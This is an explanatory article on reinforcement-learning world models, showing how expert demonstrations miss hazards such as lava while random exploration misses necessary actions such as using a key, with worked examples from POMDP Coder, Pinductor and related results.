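# Learning World Models from Demonstrations Only or from Exploration Only: Missed Hazards and Undiscovered Actions

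## World models, demonstrations and exploration: the basic concepts

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an action by an agent (a robot, or a program that acts) will change the current situation. The agent can use it to compare courses of action before taking any of them. The model learns from experience, and each of the two usual sources of experience leaves a gap. Recordings of experts at work contain no fatal accidents, such as stepping into lava, so an agent that plans with a model learned only from them may walk into lava. An agent that learns only from its own random attempts will have plenty of accidents, but it may never use a key on a locked door, in which case its model won't include what keys do. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed both failures in small simulated grid worlds in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*.

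### States, actions and rewards

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from reward. They can be illustrated with a grid of squares that has a locked door, a key on the floor and a strip of lava. A *state* is a complete description of the grid at one moment, including the agent's position and direction, the key's location and whether the door is locked. The *actions* are what the agent can do, such as turn, step forward, pick up an object or use it. A *transition* is one step of experience, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

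A *Markov decision process* combines these parts into one mathematical object. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write it as six items: the set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, the transition probabilities $P$, the reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and the distribution of starting states $d_0$. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. On a slippery floor, for example, stepping forward might move the agent one square with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1, whatever it did earlier.

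The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Short routes therefore score higher, which is also why a shortcut across lava comes out ahead in any model that treats lava as floor.

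A *hazard* is a transition with a severe, often irreversible bad outcome. Lava is the extreme case, because an agent that enters it can never leave and receives no further reward. A *necessary action* is one the agent must take to finish the task, such as using the key when the door is the only way through.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives an *observation*, such as the part of the grid in front of it, and must infer the rest. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it after every observation. In the Tiger problem, a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other, and the agent may listen before opening either. In the version Curtis and colleagues use, listening indicates the correct side with probability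 0.85. If the agent starts from even odds, hearing one noise on the left raises its belief that the tiger is there to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

### Fitting a world model and using it

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it covers learned simulators, video generators and even systems that predict observations and actions together. In the narrower sense that matters for planning, a world model is a learned estimate of $P$. It predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model predicts the next observation from the history of observations and actions.

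Fitting such a model starts from a collection $D$ of transitions. They may come from *demonstrations*, which are recorded runs of the task by a person or a competent program, or from the agent's own attempts. For a small grid, counting is enough. If the agent stepped forward from a certain square 20 times and moved ahead in 18 of them, the estimated probability of moving ahead is 0.9. For anything larger, researchers usually take a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and look for the parameters that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

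$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

Unlike counting, the network can generalise. After many examples of steps onto bare floor, it can predict the result of a step onto a floor square that appears nowhere in the data. This is very useful, but it can also mislead, because the network will make an equally definite prediction for a square of lava if no transition in $D$ distinguished lava from floor.

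There are two main ways to turn the fitted model into behaviour. One is to plan with it at the moment of acting. A *planner* is a procedure that chooses actions by comparing their outcomes in the world model. The simplest planner predicts the outcome of every possible sequence of actions up to some length and picks the sequence with the highest total reward. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again. With four actions and a horizon of ten steps there are more than a million sequences, so practical planners don't check them all. Some try a random sample of sequences and keep the best, while others build a search tree and use most of their predictions on the promising branches. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on world models that take actions described in ordinary language, names PlaNet, MuZero and TD-MPC as well-known systems that plan with a learned model.

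The other way is to train a policy on imagined runs. The model acts as a simulator, generating long sequences of predicted states and rewards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on them as though they were real. Dreamer and IRIS work like this. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, as a repeating cycle in which the agent acts and stores what happens, the world model trains on the stored data, and the policy trains on runs that the model imagines. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as moving the computation for planning into training, so that the finished agent can act quickly without search. Planning at the moment of acting is slower, but Murphy points out that it lets the designer change the reward later without retraining, because the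 same predictions can be used for any goal.

Both have similar problems with missing data, because both look for the actions with the best predicted outcome and so are drawn to states where the model wrongly predicts something good. Murphy warns that a policy may query the model at *out-of-distribution states*, which are unlike those in the training data, and that the predictions there are unreliable. Pessimistic errors are harder to notice. If the model predicts that using the key changes nothing, the planner finds no route through the door, and nothing in its predictions favors trying the key.

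### Copying the expert instead

Demonstrations also permit a method that needs no world model. *Behaviour cloning* treats the expert's choices as answers to copy. It fits a policy directly, by maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Zhu observes that a single set of recordings can be used for both behaviour cloning and learning a world model. Behaviour cloning uses the pairs of situation and action to predict what the expert would do. A world model is trained on the same pairs together with what came next, so it learns to predict how the world would respond to an action.

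The two methods therefore have different weaknesses. A perfect clone of an expert stays out of the lava because the expert did, even though nothing in the clone represents what lava does. But a clone that makes a small mistake can drift into a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and one error can lead to the next. Cloning also has no mechanism for doing better than the expert. A planner can do better, because it can put together a route that no expert took. But to do so it must rely on predictions about actions that no expert tried, which is where the lava problem arises.

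The two methods also differ in how useful a bad demonstration is. Curtis and colleagues make no assumption about the quality of their demonstrations because they are learning a model, not a policy. A recording of someone stepping into lava by mistake would be a bad example to copy, but it could be the most useful recording in the set for learning a world model.

### What the data cover

Every policy meets some situations often and others never. Its *visitation distribution* records how often it takes each action in each state. Jiang and Xie define it with the same discounting as the reward:

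$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The probability on the right is the chance that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Much of the literature calls the resulting distribution an occupancy measure. For the expert in the grid, nearly all the weight is on the safe path to the goal, and the pair "next to the lava, step forward into it" has weight zero. For an agent that moves at random, the weight is spread over the area around its starting point, and very little is on "at the door, holding the key, use it", because the agent must first take several particular actions to get there.

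*Data coverage* is how much of the set of possible state-action pairs appears in the data. A plain percentage can mislead because some missing pairs matter far more than others, so theorists tend to measure coverage with respect to a particular policy. They divide the share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the data, and report the largest ratio. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the largest ratio is at least 100. In a guarantee that Jiang and Xie derive for estimating how well a policy will perform, a ratio of 100 requires 100 times as many transitions as a ratio of 1. If the policy ever uses a pair that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

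The ratio depends heavily on which policy it is calculated for. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, for the best possible policy, a ratio near 1 indicates expert data. The stronger condition, a bounded ratio for every policy, requires highly exploratory data. A set of demonstrations can therefore meet the first standard and fail the second completely. A planner that relies on its model's predictions without checking them needs something closer to the second, because it compares the expert's route with all the routes the expert never took, including the path across the lava.

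The transition probabilities are the same whoever is acting, but the policy that collects the data determines which of them the model can learn. The fitting formula above has one term for each recorded transition, so if a state-action pair never occurs, the model's prediction for it does not affect the fit. Another ten thousand runs by the same careful expert would sharpen the estimates along the safe path but still include no step into the lava. Filling that gap requires a change in who acts or how they act, unless the model happens to generalise correctly from something similar or uses information from another source.

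### Two meanings of "online" and "offline"

"Online" and "offline" usually describe where the data come from. *Offline-only learning* uses a fixed set of recorded data, with no new interaction. *Online-only learning* uses data the agent gathers by acting, with no demonstrations. *Hybrid learning* uses both. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains the practical difference in terms of coverage: an online agent can choose to visit informative places, whereas an offline agent is limited to the places the recorded policy visited.

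The fixed data set used in offline learning may come from an earlier agent's clumsy attempts rather than from an expert, and some of the offline agents that Chen and colleagues study train on such data. An online agent still has to decide what to try, and it may explore poorly. Under *random exploration*, it tries actions by chance, without regard to what is still unknown. A common version takes the action that looks best on most steps and a random action on the rest. Under *directed exploration*, the agent chooses actions because their outcomes are still uncertain.

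An agent that acts for itself gets one kind of correction almost automatically. If its model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, its policy will tend to go there, and the next batch of data will contain what really happened. Chen and colleagues call this self-correction. It works on errors of optimism, but the agent has to actually make the mistake, which in the case of lava means dying at least once. It helps much less with the key, because an agent whose model predicts no benefit from using the key has no reason to try it.

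The words "online" and "offline" have a different meaning in planning. An online planner works out what to do from the current situation and replans at each step, while an offline planner computes a policy in advance. Murphy calls planning at the moment of acting "online" and training on imagined runs "offline". The two senses are independent, so a system can learn online and plan offline, or learn offline and plan online. DreamerV3 in its usual form learns online, because it gathers its own data as it goes, but in Murphy's terms it plans offline, because it trains its policy on imagined runs. The offline-only version of the system that Curtis and colleagues built learns its model only from ten recorded demonstrations, but it plans online, starting afresh after every observation.

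## An experiment that shows both failures

The lava and key failures come from tests of POMDP Coder, a system that Curtis and colleagues built to learn a world model from very little data. A large language model writes the world model as a set of short programs, the system checks those programs against recorded experience, and a planner uses them to choose actions. POMDP Coder normally learns from both demonstrations and its own attempts. The researchers found the two failures when they ran it with each source removed in turn.

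### How POMDP Coder learns and plans

The model consists of four programs. One generates starting states, one predicts the next state, one predicts what the agent will observe, and one computes the reward and whether the episode (a single attempt at the task) has ended. They are *probabilistic programs*, meaning ordinary Python code that can include random draws. A short rule in code can cover many situations. For example, "walls block movement" applies to every wall in every layout. A baseline that used tables of counts did badly in these experiments because such tables apply only to the exact states in the data, and many of the tasks had far more possible starting states than the demonstrations could include.

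For each program, the language model receives a description of the environment, a code template that names the parts of the state, and a few sample records. It writes a first draft, and the system gives the draft a *coverage score*, the share of recorded outcomes to which it assigns non-zero probability:

$$\text{coverage}(P_\theta, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\big[P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) > 0\big].$$

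For the transition program, $x_i$ is a recorded state and action, and $y_i$ is the state that followed. The bracket equals 1 if the program allows that outcome and 0 otherwise, so a draft that allows 190 of 200 recorded outcomes scores 0.95. Curtis and colleagues also tried scores that compare whole probability distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less clear feedback.

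If a draft's coverage is below 1, the system asks the language model to repair it. The prompt includes up to five situations in which the draft ruled out something that really happened, along with what the draft predicted instead. The new version joins the pool of drafts. The system keeps a Beta distribution for each draft to represent uncertainty about how good it is. A first draft with coverage $c$ gets $\text{Beta}(1+25c,\ 1+25(1-c))$, so a coverage of 0.8 gives $\text{Beta}(21, 6)$, with a mean of about 0.78. To choose the next draft to repair, the system draws a random number from each distribution and takes the draft with the highest draw, so it usually picks a good draft but sometimes picks a weaker one. The loop stops when a draft reaches a coverage of 1 or after 25 repairs, and the system adds the best draft to the model.

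During an episode, the agent keeps a small sample of guesses about the hidden state and discards those that its observations contradict. The planner searches possible sequences of actions and observations for high reward and avoids those that depend on unlikely outcomes. It can also use a term that favors actions that reduce uncertainty about the state, but Curtis and colleagues set that term's weight to zero in the grid tasks. Even with a positive weight, the term would only reward finding out where things are, and nothing else in the planner encourages the agent to try an action because its effect is unknown.

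When the episode ends, the system adds its record to the data and can start repair again. The system generously assumes that the agent now learns the true state at every step, including everything it could not see at the time. A simulator can easily supply these states. With a real robot, someone would have to label them, install external cameras or have the robot explore the whole area afterwards.

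### Removing one source of data

Curtis and colleagues tested the system on seven simulated problems. Two of them, Tiger and RockSample, are standard in research on partial observability. In RockSample, a rover must decide which rocks are worth sampling. The other five come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, which the researchers modified so that the exact versions could not have appeared in the language model's training data. These include an empty room, a room with the goal in a random corner and a set of connected rooms. In the Lava task, a column of lava with a single gap divides a 10 by 10 grid, and the column's position changes between episodes. In Unlock, the agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the next room.

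The full system started with ten human demonstrations and went on learning from its own episodes. The offline-only version had the same demonstrations but never updated its model, while the online-only version learned from its own episodes without any demonstrations. Each method ran with five learning seeds (independent repetitions with different random numbers) and ten episodes per seed. Each method's score is its discounted return divided by that of an oracle, which used the same kind of planner with correct, hand-written models. A score of 1 means that the planner got the same return with the learned model as with the correct ones.

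The full system matched or beat every baseline in every task, and it beat the offline-only and online-only versions in most of them. Curtis and colleagues describe missing transitions as a common failure of the offline-only version. For example, the agent walks into lava because its model has no rule that lava causes death. The online-only version had trouble discovering useful actions. In Unlock, the model could learn what the key does only if the agent happened to use it, and random actions rarely led it to do so.

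The paper gives examples of these failures but does not report how many offline-only episodes ended in lava or how many online-only runs never opened the door. The error bars are also calculated as if all 50 episodes were independent, but the ten episodes in each seed share one learning history, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the error bars show.

The number of programs the language model wrote gives some independent support. In Lava, the full system wrote an average of 0.19 new reward programs during online learning, compared with none in the other four MiniGrid tasks. A rule about death in lava belongs in the reward program, which reports the end of an episode. In Unlock, the system wrote an average of 0.40 new transition programs, the highest of the seven tasks, and a rule about keys and doors belongs in the transition program. The counts don't show what prompted each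 rewrite, but these are the programs one would expect to change if the agent's own experience was filling gaps in the demonstrations.

### A perfect score without the lava rule

After learning from the demonstrations, the Lava model's transition and reward programs both had coverage scores of 1.00 on the demonstrations used for repair and on those held back for testing. By the system's own measure, the programs needed no further repair, but an agent that relied on models learned this way walked into lava.

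The formula explains how this can happen, although Curtis and colleagues do not make this argument. Like the fitting formula for neural networks, the coverage score leaves out predictions about steps that nobody recorded. So if no demonstration includes a step into lava, a reward program that ends the episode there can score the same as one that treats lava as bare floor. Holding back some demonstrations for testing does not help, because the people who made them avoided lava too. Repair stops at a score of 1, so the language model never gets a prompt to revise the program.

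In Lava, most of the repair effort went into describing the possible starting layouts, including where the lava might be. The language model wrote about 23 programs for this, and only about two each for transitions and rewards. The starting-state program still scored only 0.56 on the held-out demonstrations. Layouts vary from one demonstration to the next, so mistakes about them lower the score.

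Even if the data included a death, the coverage score would be weak protection against underestimating the danger of lava. It checks only whether the program allows the recorded outcome, so a program that gave death in lava a probability of 1% would pass. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the score indirectly rewards overly broad predictions.

A stricter score is of limited help because a mostly accurate program can still lead to poor plans. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) scored programs on the share of next states, rewards and episode endings they predicted exactly. The data included random behavior as well as better runs. Planning results still lagged behind accuracy, often because the programs mispredicted episode endings, which are rare in recorded data. In a simplified version of the game Read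 to Fight Monsters, a program with 71% accuracy gave a planner only 31% of the advantage over random play that the true model gave. Planning with the program matched planning with the true model only when the program was completely accurate.

### Why general knowledge did not fill the gap

Curtis and colleagues do not explain why the first draft lacked the rule about lava. One might expect the rule to appear there with or without a demonstration, because language models learn from a lot of text in which lava is deadly, and MiniGrid's code is public.

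A clue comes from a later paper, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), which reran POMDP Coder as a comparison for its own system and includes one of POMDP Coder's exchanges with the language model about the Lava task. The task description mentions "a vertical wall of lava", and the first transition program wrongly treats lava as a wall that blocks movement. In MiniGrid, the agent can enter lava, which ends the episode. The mistake is safe, though, because a planner using this program will not try to enter lava.

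During the repair step, the system then showed the language model recorded moves that the program had ruled out. The language model inferred that lava must be passable and deleted the check that had protected the agent. The printed coordinates suggest that the real error was in the grid lookup, where the program had swapped rows and columns and so treated an ordinary step onto floor beside the lava as a step into it. Deleting the check improved the fit to the data because it allowed those moves. After that, the agent's safety depended entirely on the reward program, which the language model writes in a separate call. If the demonstrations contain no deaths, that program can fit the data without mentioning lava.

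This is a single exchange that used different recordings from the original experiment, so it cannot establish what went wrong there. It does show that correct general knowledge can enter a model in a slightly wrong form and then be lost during repair, because the score measures accuracy only on the data.

### Pinductor: learning without the hidden states

Six and colleagues' own system, Pinductor, drops the assumption that the agent learns the true states after each episode. The language model still receives a task description and a template with named objects, but the recordings contain only actions, observations, rewards and whether the episode ended. Without true states to compare with, Pinductor simulates a set of possible hidden states under each draft and scores the draft by how well those states fit the recorded observations. A simulated state at distance $d$ from the real observation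 gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d/0.2}$. If a perfect match has weight 1, a state with only the agent's direction wrong is at distance 1 and has a weight of about 0.007.

This score also depends only on recorded steps. Pinductor partly compensates by giving the language model a list of situations where different drafts predict different results, including results of actions the agent did not take. The list can reveal a gap in the data, but it cannot help if every draft makes the same wrong prediction, and it does not affect the score.

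The researchers also changed the demonstrations. They report that the original POMDP Coder data contained only successful expert runs, which in Lava might never show what happens when an agent steps into the lava. For the MiniGrid tasks, they chose ten trajectories, some successful and some failed, and gave the same ten to both systems. Each system then had three online episodes. The table gives the mean reward, with the share of episodes won in brackets. The first three rows average ten seeds and the single-call row averages 50, with three episodes per seed.

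| Method | Online learning episodes | Lava | Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct models, same planner | none | 0.564 (90%) | 0.748 (100%) |
| POMDP Coder | 3 | 0.599 (90%) | 0.401 (70%) |
| Pinductor | 3 | 0.594 (83%) | 0.357 (53%) |
| Pinductor, one call to the language model | none | 0.058 (8%) | 0.078 (11%) |
| DreamerV3, no demonstrations | 1,000 | 0.000 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) |
| DreamerV3 with the same demonstrations | 1,000 | 0.257 (39%) | 0.623 (87%) |

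POMDP Coder's 90% in Lava came without any online updates. The software updates the model only if a new episode lowers the coverage score, and none did in these MiniGrid tests. A model learned entirely from recordings that included failures was therefore enough to cross the lava safely most of the time. This result doesn't show that the failures alone were responsible, because Six and colleagues do not report the same test with successes only. They say only that mixed data improved performance in some environments.

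The single-call row shows how well the language model does with only its prior knowledge and a look at the recordings. One draft, with no repair or online learning, won 8% of Lava episodes, compared with 83% for the full pipeline. Because the full pipeline adds both repair and three online episodes, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Prior knowledge still mattered, and much of it depended on the written task description. Without it, Pinductor's mean reward fell to 0.000 in Lava but only to 0.243 in Unlock, though these figures come from just nine episodes per task. In another test, Six and colleagues gave the language model sequences of actions and observations, with no description, rewards or signal that an episode had ended. In most runs it identified the key, the door and the action that opens the door, but it never identified lava as a hazard. The key's effect is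 visible in the observations, because a locked door becomes an open one, whereas the harm from lava appears in the reward and the end of the episode, which this test left out.

Results from DreamerV3, which learns a neural network model instead of writing code, are rough evidence that the problem is not limited to language models. After 1,000 episodes without demonstrations, it won no episodes in either task. Starting with the same ten recorded demonstrations raised its win rate to 87% in Unlock but only 39% in Lava. The result without demonstrations comes from one training run and the result with them from three, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in Unlock is very large.

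### A rule the demonstrations left open

Six and colleagues also built a task in which they could trace failure to one missing fact. In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and must stack six numbered blocks in order. It sees only the column it is at and the block it holds. The 15 demonstrations came from a program that always finds a shortest solution, so in 780 steps the gripper never pushed against either end of the row. In the actual task, a gripper that pushes against an end stays where it is, but the demonstrations fit equally well with a rule that makes it reappear at the opposite end.

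The task is small enough to compare each learned program with the real environment on all 423,360 combinations of state and action. After learning from the demonstrations, eight of ten runs had the correct rule and two had the wraparound rule. The demonstrations were consistent with both rules, so the eight successes may only reflect the language model's prior. The two wrong programs mispredicted a sixth of all transitions, and both kept the error through all three online episodes. Three other runs started with a correct model but picked up the wraparound rule during online repair, and only one of them recovered.

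Episodes with a correct model had a mean return of 0.257, almost exactly what the true model achieved. Episodes with the wraparound rule had a mean return of zero, and 38% of the gripper's actions in them changed nothing, compared with 6% under correct models. The gripper apparently kept pushing against the end of the row. Acting is supposed to expose this kind of optimistic error, and the new recordings very likely contained the evidence against it. But self-correction also requires the learner to draw the right conclusion from the new data, and the repair step often failed to do so.

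In Lava, by contrast, a wrong rule about movement did little harm. Half of Pinductor's ten Lava runs ended with a model in which lava blocks movement, the same mistake as in POMDP Coder's first draft. These runs averaged 0.457, against 0.514 for runs with an exact model. Six and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the error changes which action looks best. Moving into lava doesn't help the agent whether it ends the episode or is impossible, so the planner avoids it under either rule. The wraparound rule makes a useless move look like a shortcut, so the planner takes it. Treating lava as floor also creates a false shortcut.

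### Small worlds with named parts

All of these tasks have a few discrete actions and a state that a person has divided into named parts, such as walls, keys and doors. They are good for tracing a failure to a single rule, but a poor guide to how often such failures occur elsewhere. Curtis and colleagues also ran POMDP Coder on a real robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot that searched two rooms for an apple. Only the apple's position varied, and they did not test the offline-only and online-only versions on the robot.

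The results also vary considerably between runs. When Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request for the Block task 50 times, it returned an exactly correct program 36% of the time. With ten seeds per task, differences such as 90% versus 83% in Lava mean little.

Program-based models have had less success with continuous motion. In the physics-based and other continuous-control tasks that Dainese and colleagues tried, the best programs predicted about 40% of outcomes correctly. Pinductor and POMDP Coder both did poorly in preliminary trials of balancing a pole on a cart. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to build program-based models for more complex, non-grid worlds.

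## Why expert demonstrations cannot reveal a hazard

The Lava model that Curtis and colleagues tested matched every recorded transition but lacked the rule that lava kills. Any method that chooses a world model by its fit to expert recordings can miss a hazard in the same way.

### What the fit leaves undecided

The fitting formula includes only recorded transitions, so two models that differ only on actions the expert never took get the same score. The effect of lava is therefore *non-identifiable* in statistical terms, meaning that the data are compatible with more than one answer.

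The model must still make a prediction for the untried state-action pair. If the model is a table of counts, its designer chooses that prediction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives every possible next state the same probability, and explains that this is only to keep the table's probabilities valid. A neural network's prediction comes from its other training examples, so it looks much more like something the network has learned about the pair.

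Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a related result about predicting whether an action will succeed. Each of their records has a context $x_i$ (the task and what the robot has observed), an action $a_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose that the data show only one action in each context, so that $a_i = \pi(x_i)$ for some rule $\pi$. Proposition 1 states that for every predictor $f(x,a)$ there is another predictor that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. The proof is short. Define

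$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

For every record, $h(x_i) = f(x_i, \pi(x_i)) = f(x_i, a_i)$. The two predictors therefore make the same predictions, so their total losses are equal.

If all the recordings end in success, a predictor that always outputs "success" fits them perfectly. Such a predictor would be an extreme case of *optimism bias*, a world model's tendency to predict success or safety for actions that fail. Xu and colleagues also measured this bias in released robot world models.

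Proposition 1 shows that a predictor can fit the data while ignoring actions, but not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues point out that a network uses the same parameters in many contexts, so examples from related contexts may still lead it to correct predictions about untried actions. But those examples can also mislead it, as in the lava grid, where they are all steps onto ordinary floor. The proposition also does not cover an expert who acts differently on different visits to the same context.

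A second proposition in the same paper shows what kind of data would expose the problem. Suppose two records have the same context but different actions, and one action succeeded while the other failed. A predictor that ignores actions must give both records the same probability of success. The best it can do is predict 50% for each, for a total logarithmic loss of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring that loss close to zero. Demonstrations by careful experts rarely contain such pairs because they rarely include failures.

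### The lava shortcut in numbers

In this example, an agent can move north, south, east or west on a grid. The start is on the bottom row, and the goal is four squares east of it. Lava covers the bottom two squares of the column halfway between them. The expert goes around the lava by taking two steps north, four east and two south. The direct route is four steps east, but the second step enters the lava, which ends the episode without a reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.98.

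A model learned from the expert's runs treats lava as floor, so it predicts that both routes reach the goal:

| Route | Steps | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lava | 8 | $0.98^8 = 0.851$ | 0.851 |
| Straight across | 4 | $0.98^4 = 0.922$ | 0 |

The planner takes the shortcut because 0.922 is greater than 0.851, but it receives no reward. Its model is exactly right about the expert's route, and the planner's arithmetic is correct.

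More demonstrations would not reveal the hazard. The 80,000 transitions in 10,000 runs include 40,000 steps east across ordinary floor, but none into the lava. A model that generalises from those steps will, if anything, assign a higher probability to the shortcut working.

The agent would avoid the lava if its model gave stepping into it even a small probability $q$ of death. The shortcut would then be worth $0.922(1-q)$, which is less than 0.851 once $q$ is above about 0.08. But the model fits the recordings equally well whether $q$ is 0, 0.08 or 1.

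### Why planning makes the gap worse

A plan can have the best predicted result because it is good or because the model overrates it, and comparing more plans makes it more likely that an overrated one wins. Suppose a world contains 20 fatal shortcuts, and the model has an independent 10% chance of rating each one above the safe route. The chance that it rates at least one above the safe route is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The planner will therefore usually pick a fatal shortcut, even though the model rates most of them correctly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) accordingly describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

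Random noise can produce the same effect with only two options. In an example from Chen, Chi and colleagues, the first option has an average reward of 1 and the second an average of 0, and each observed reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain many trials of the first option and only one of the second, so they are very close to expert data. An agent that chooses the option with the higher observed average still gets, on average, at least 0.075 less reward than it would by always choosing the first option. More trials of the first option don't remove this loss, because the single trial of the second may have given a high reward by chance.

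Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of longer search. One test used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, in a task where the agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. The plans' success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

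They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so longer search does not always cause this many failures. The errors in the door task came partly from position labels in the training data that did not match the images, so the door result is evidence about search rather than about missing demonstrations.

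Bad plans are hard to detect from the model's predictions alone. In the door task, the predicted end state of nearly every failed plan was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Tian and colleagues had more success with a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised the final success rate from 39% to 76%. But the penalty would probably not catch the lava shortcut, because a model that treats lava as floor predicts exactly the movement that a step east should produce.

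*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the lava grid, in which a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp had missed, and the trained planner exploited this error. The researchers argue that better search could not correct such a prediction. They retrained the model on the planner's failed runs, then retrained the planner. Success on the harder goals rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with another.

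Researchers call this general problem *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversal in ranking, where one policy is better in reality but another is better in the model. The two lava routes meet this definition, since their true values are 0.851 and 0 and their values in the model are 0.851 and 0.922. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose among all policies, or even among all nearly optimal ones, though many of the reversals may be too small to matter. It also derives a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size, but this horizon depends on the model's largest error anywhere. If the model is completely wrong about even one action, the horizon is little more than one step.

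### Why copying the expert fails differently

Behaviour cloning never compares the two routes, so the false value of 0.922 cannot affect its choice. Its weakness is drift, in which one mistake leads to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a cloned policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples resemble the training examples.

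*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their bound for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. If the clone picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and the task lasts $H$ steps with a reward of up to 1 per step, the expected loss compared with the expert is at most on the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

One factor of $H$ appears because there are $H$ chances to make the first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 10 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step task. For a 1,000-step task, it reaches the maximum possible value of 1,000.

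Cloning does well on the lava task because the task is only eight steps long. A clone that errs on 1% of steps makes no mistakes about 92% of the time ($0.99^8$), so its average return is at least 0.785, compared with zero for the planner with the faulty model.

More demonstrations also help the clone, because each one adds information about the choices the clone has to copy. Its error rate on the expert's states falls roughly in proportion to $|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The added demonstrations do not correct the planner's mistake about lava.

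### Measuring error where the planner goes

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, makes this difference precise. It limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its true value. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V_\theta^\pi - V^\pi\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta^\pi}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

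Here $V_\theta^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the model, and $V^\pi$ is its true value. TV is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The average is weighted by $d_\theta^\pi$, the visitation distribution of $\pi$ in the model, so an error counts in proportion to how often the policy goes there in the model.

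The model makes no errors on the expert's route, so the bound is zero and the predicted value of 0.851 must be right. For the shortcut, the step into the lava has a distance of 1 and a weight of $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. That step alone gives a bound of about 96. The actual error is 0.922, and no policy in any world with these rewards and this discount factor could earn more than 50. The bound is too loose here to predict the size of the error, but the lemma shows which errors matter.

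The bound also has a worst-case form, which ignores the policy and uses the largest error at any state-action pair. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the tightest possible version of this form. Even that version gives a bound of 49, out of a maximum of 50, for a model that is completely wrong about one step.

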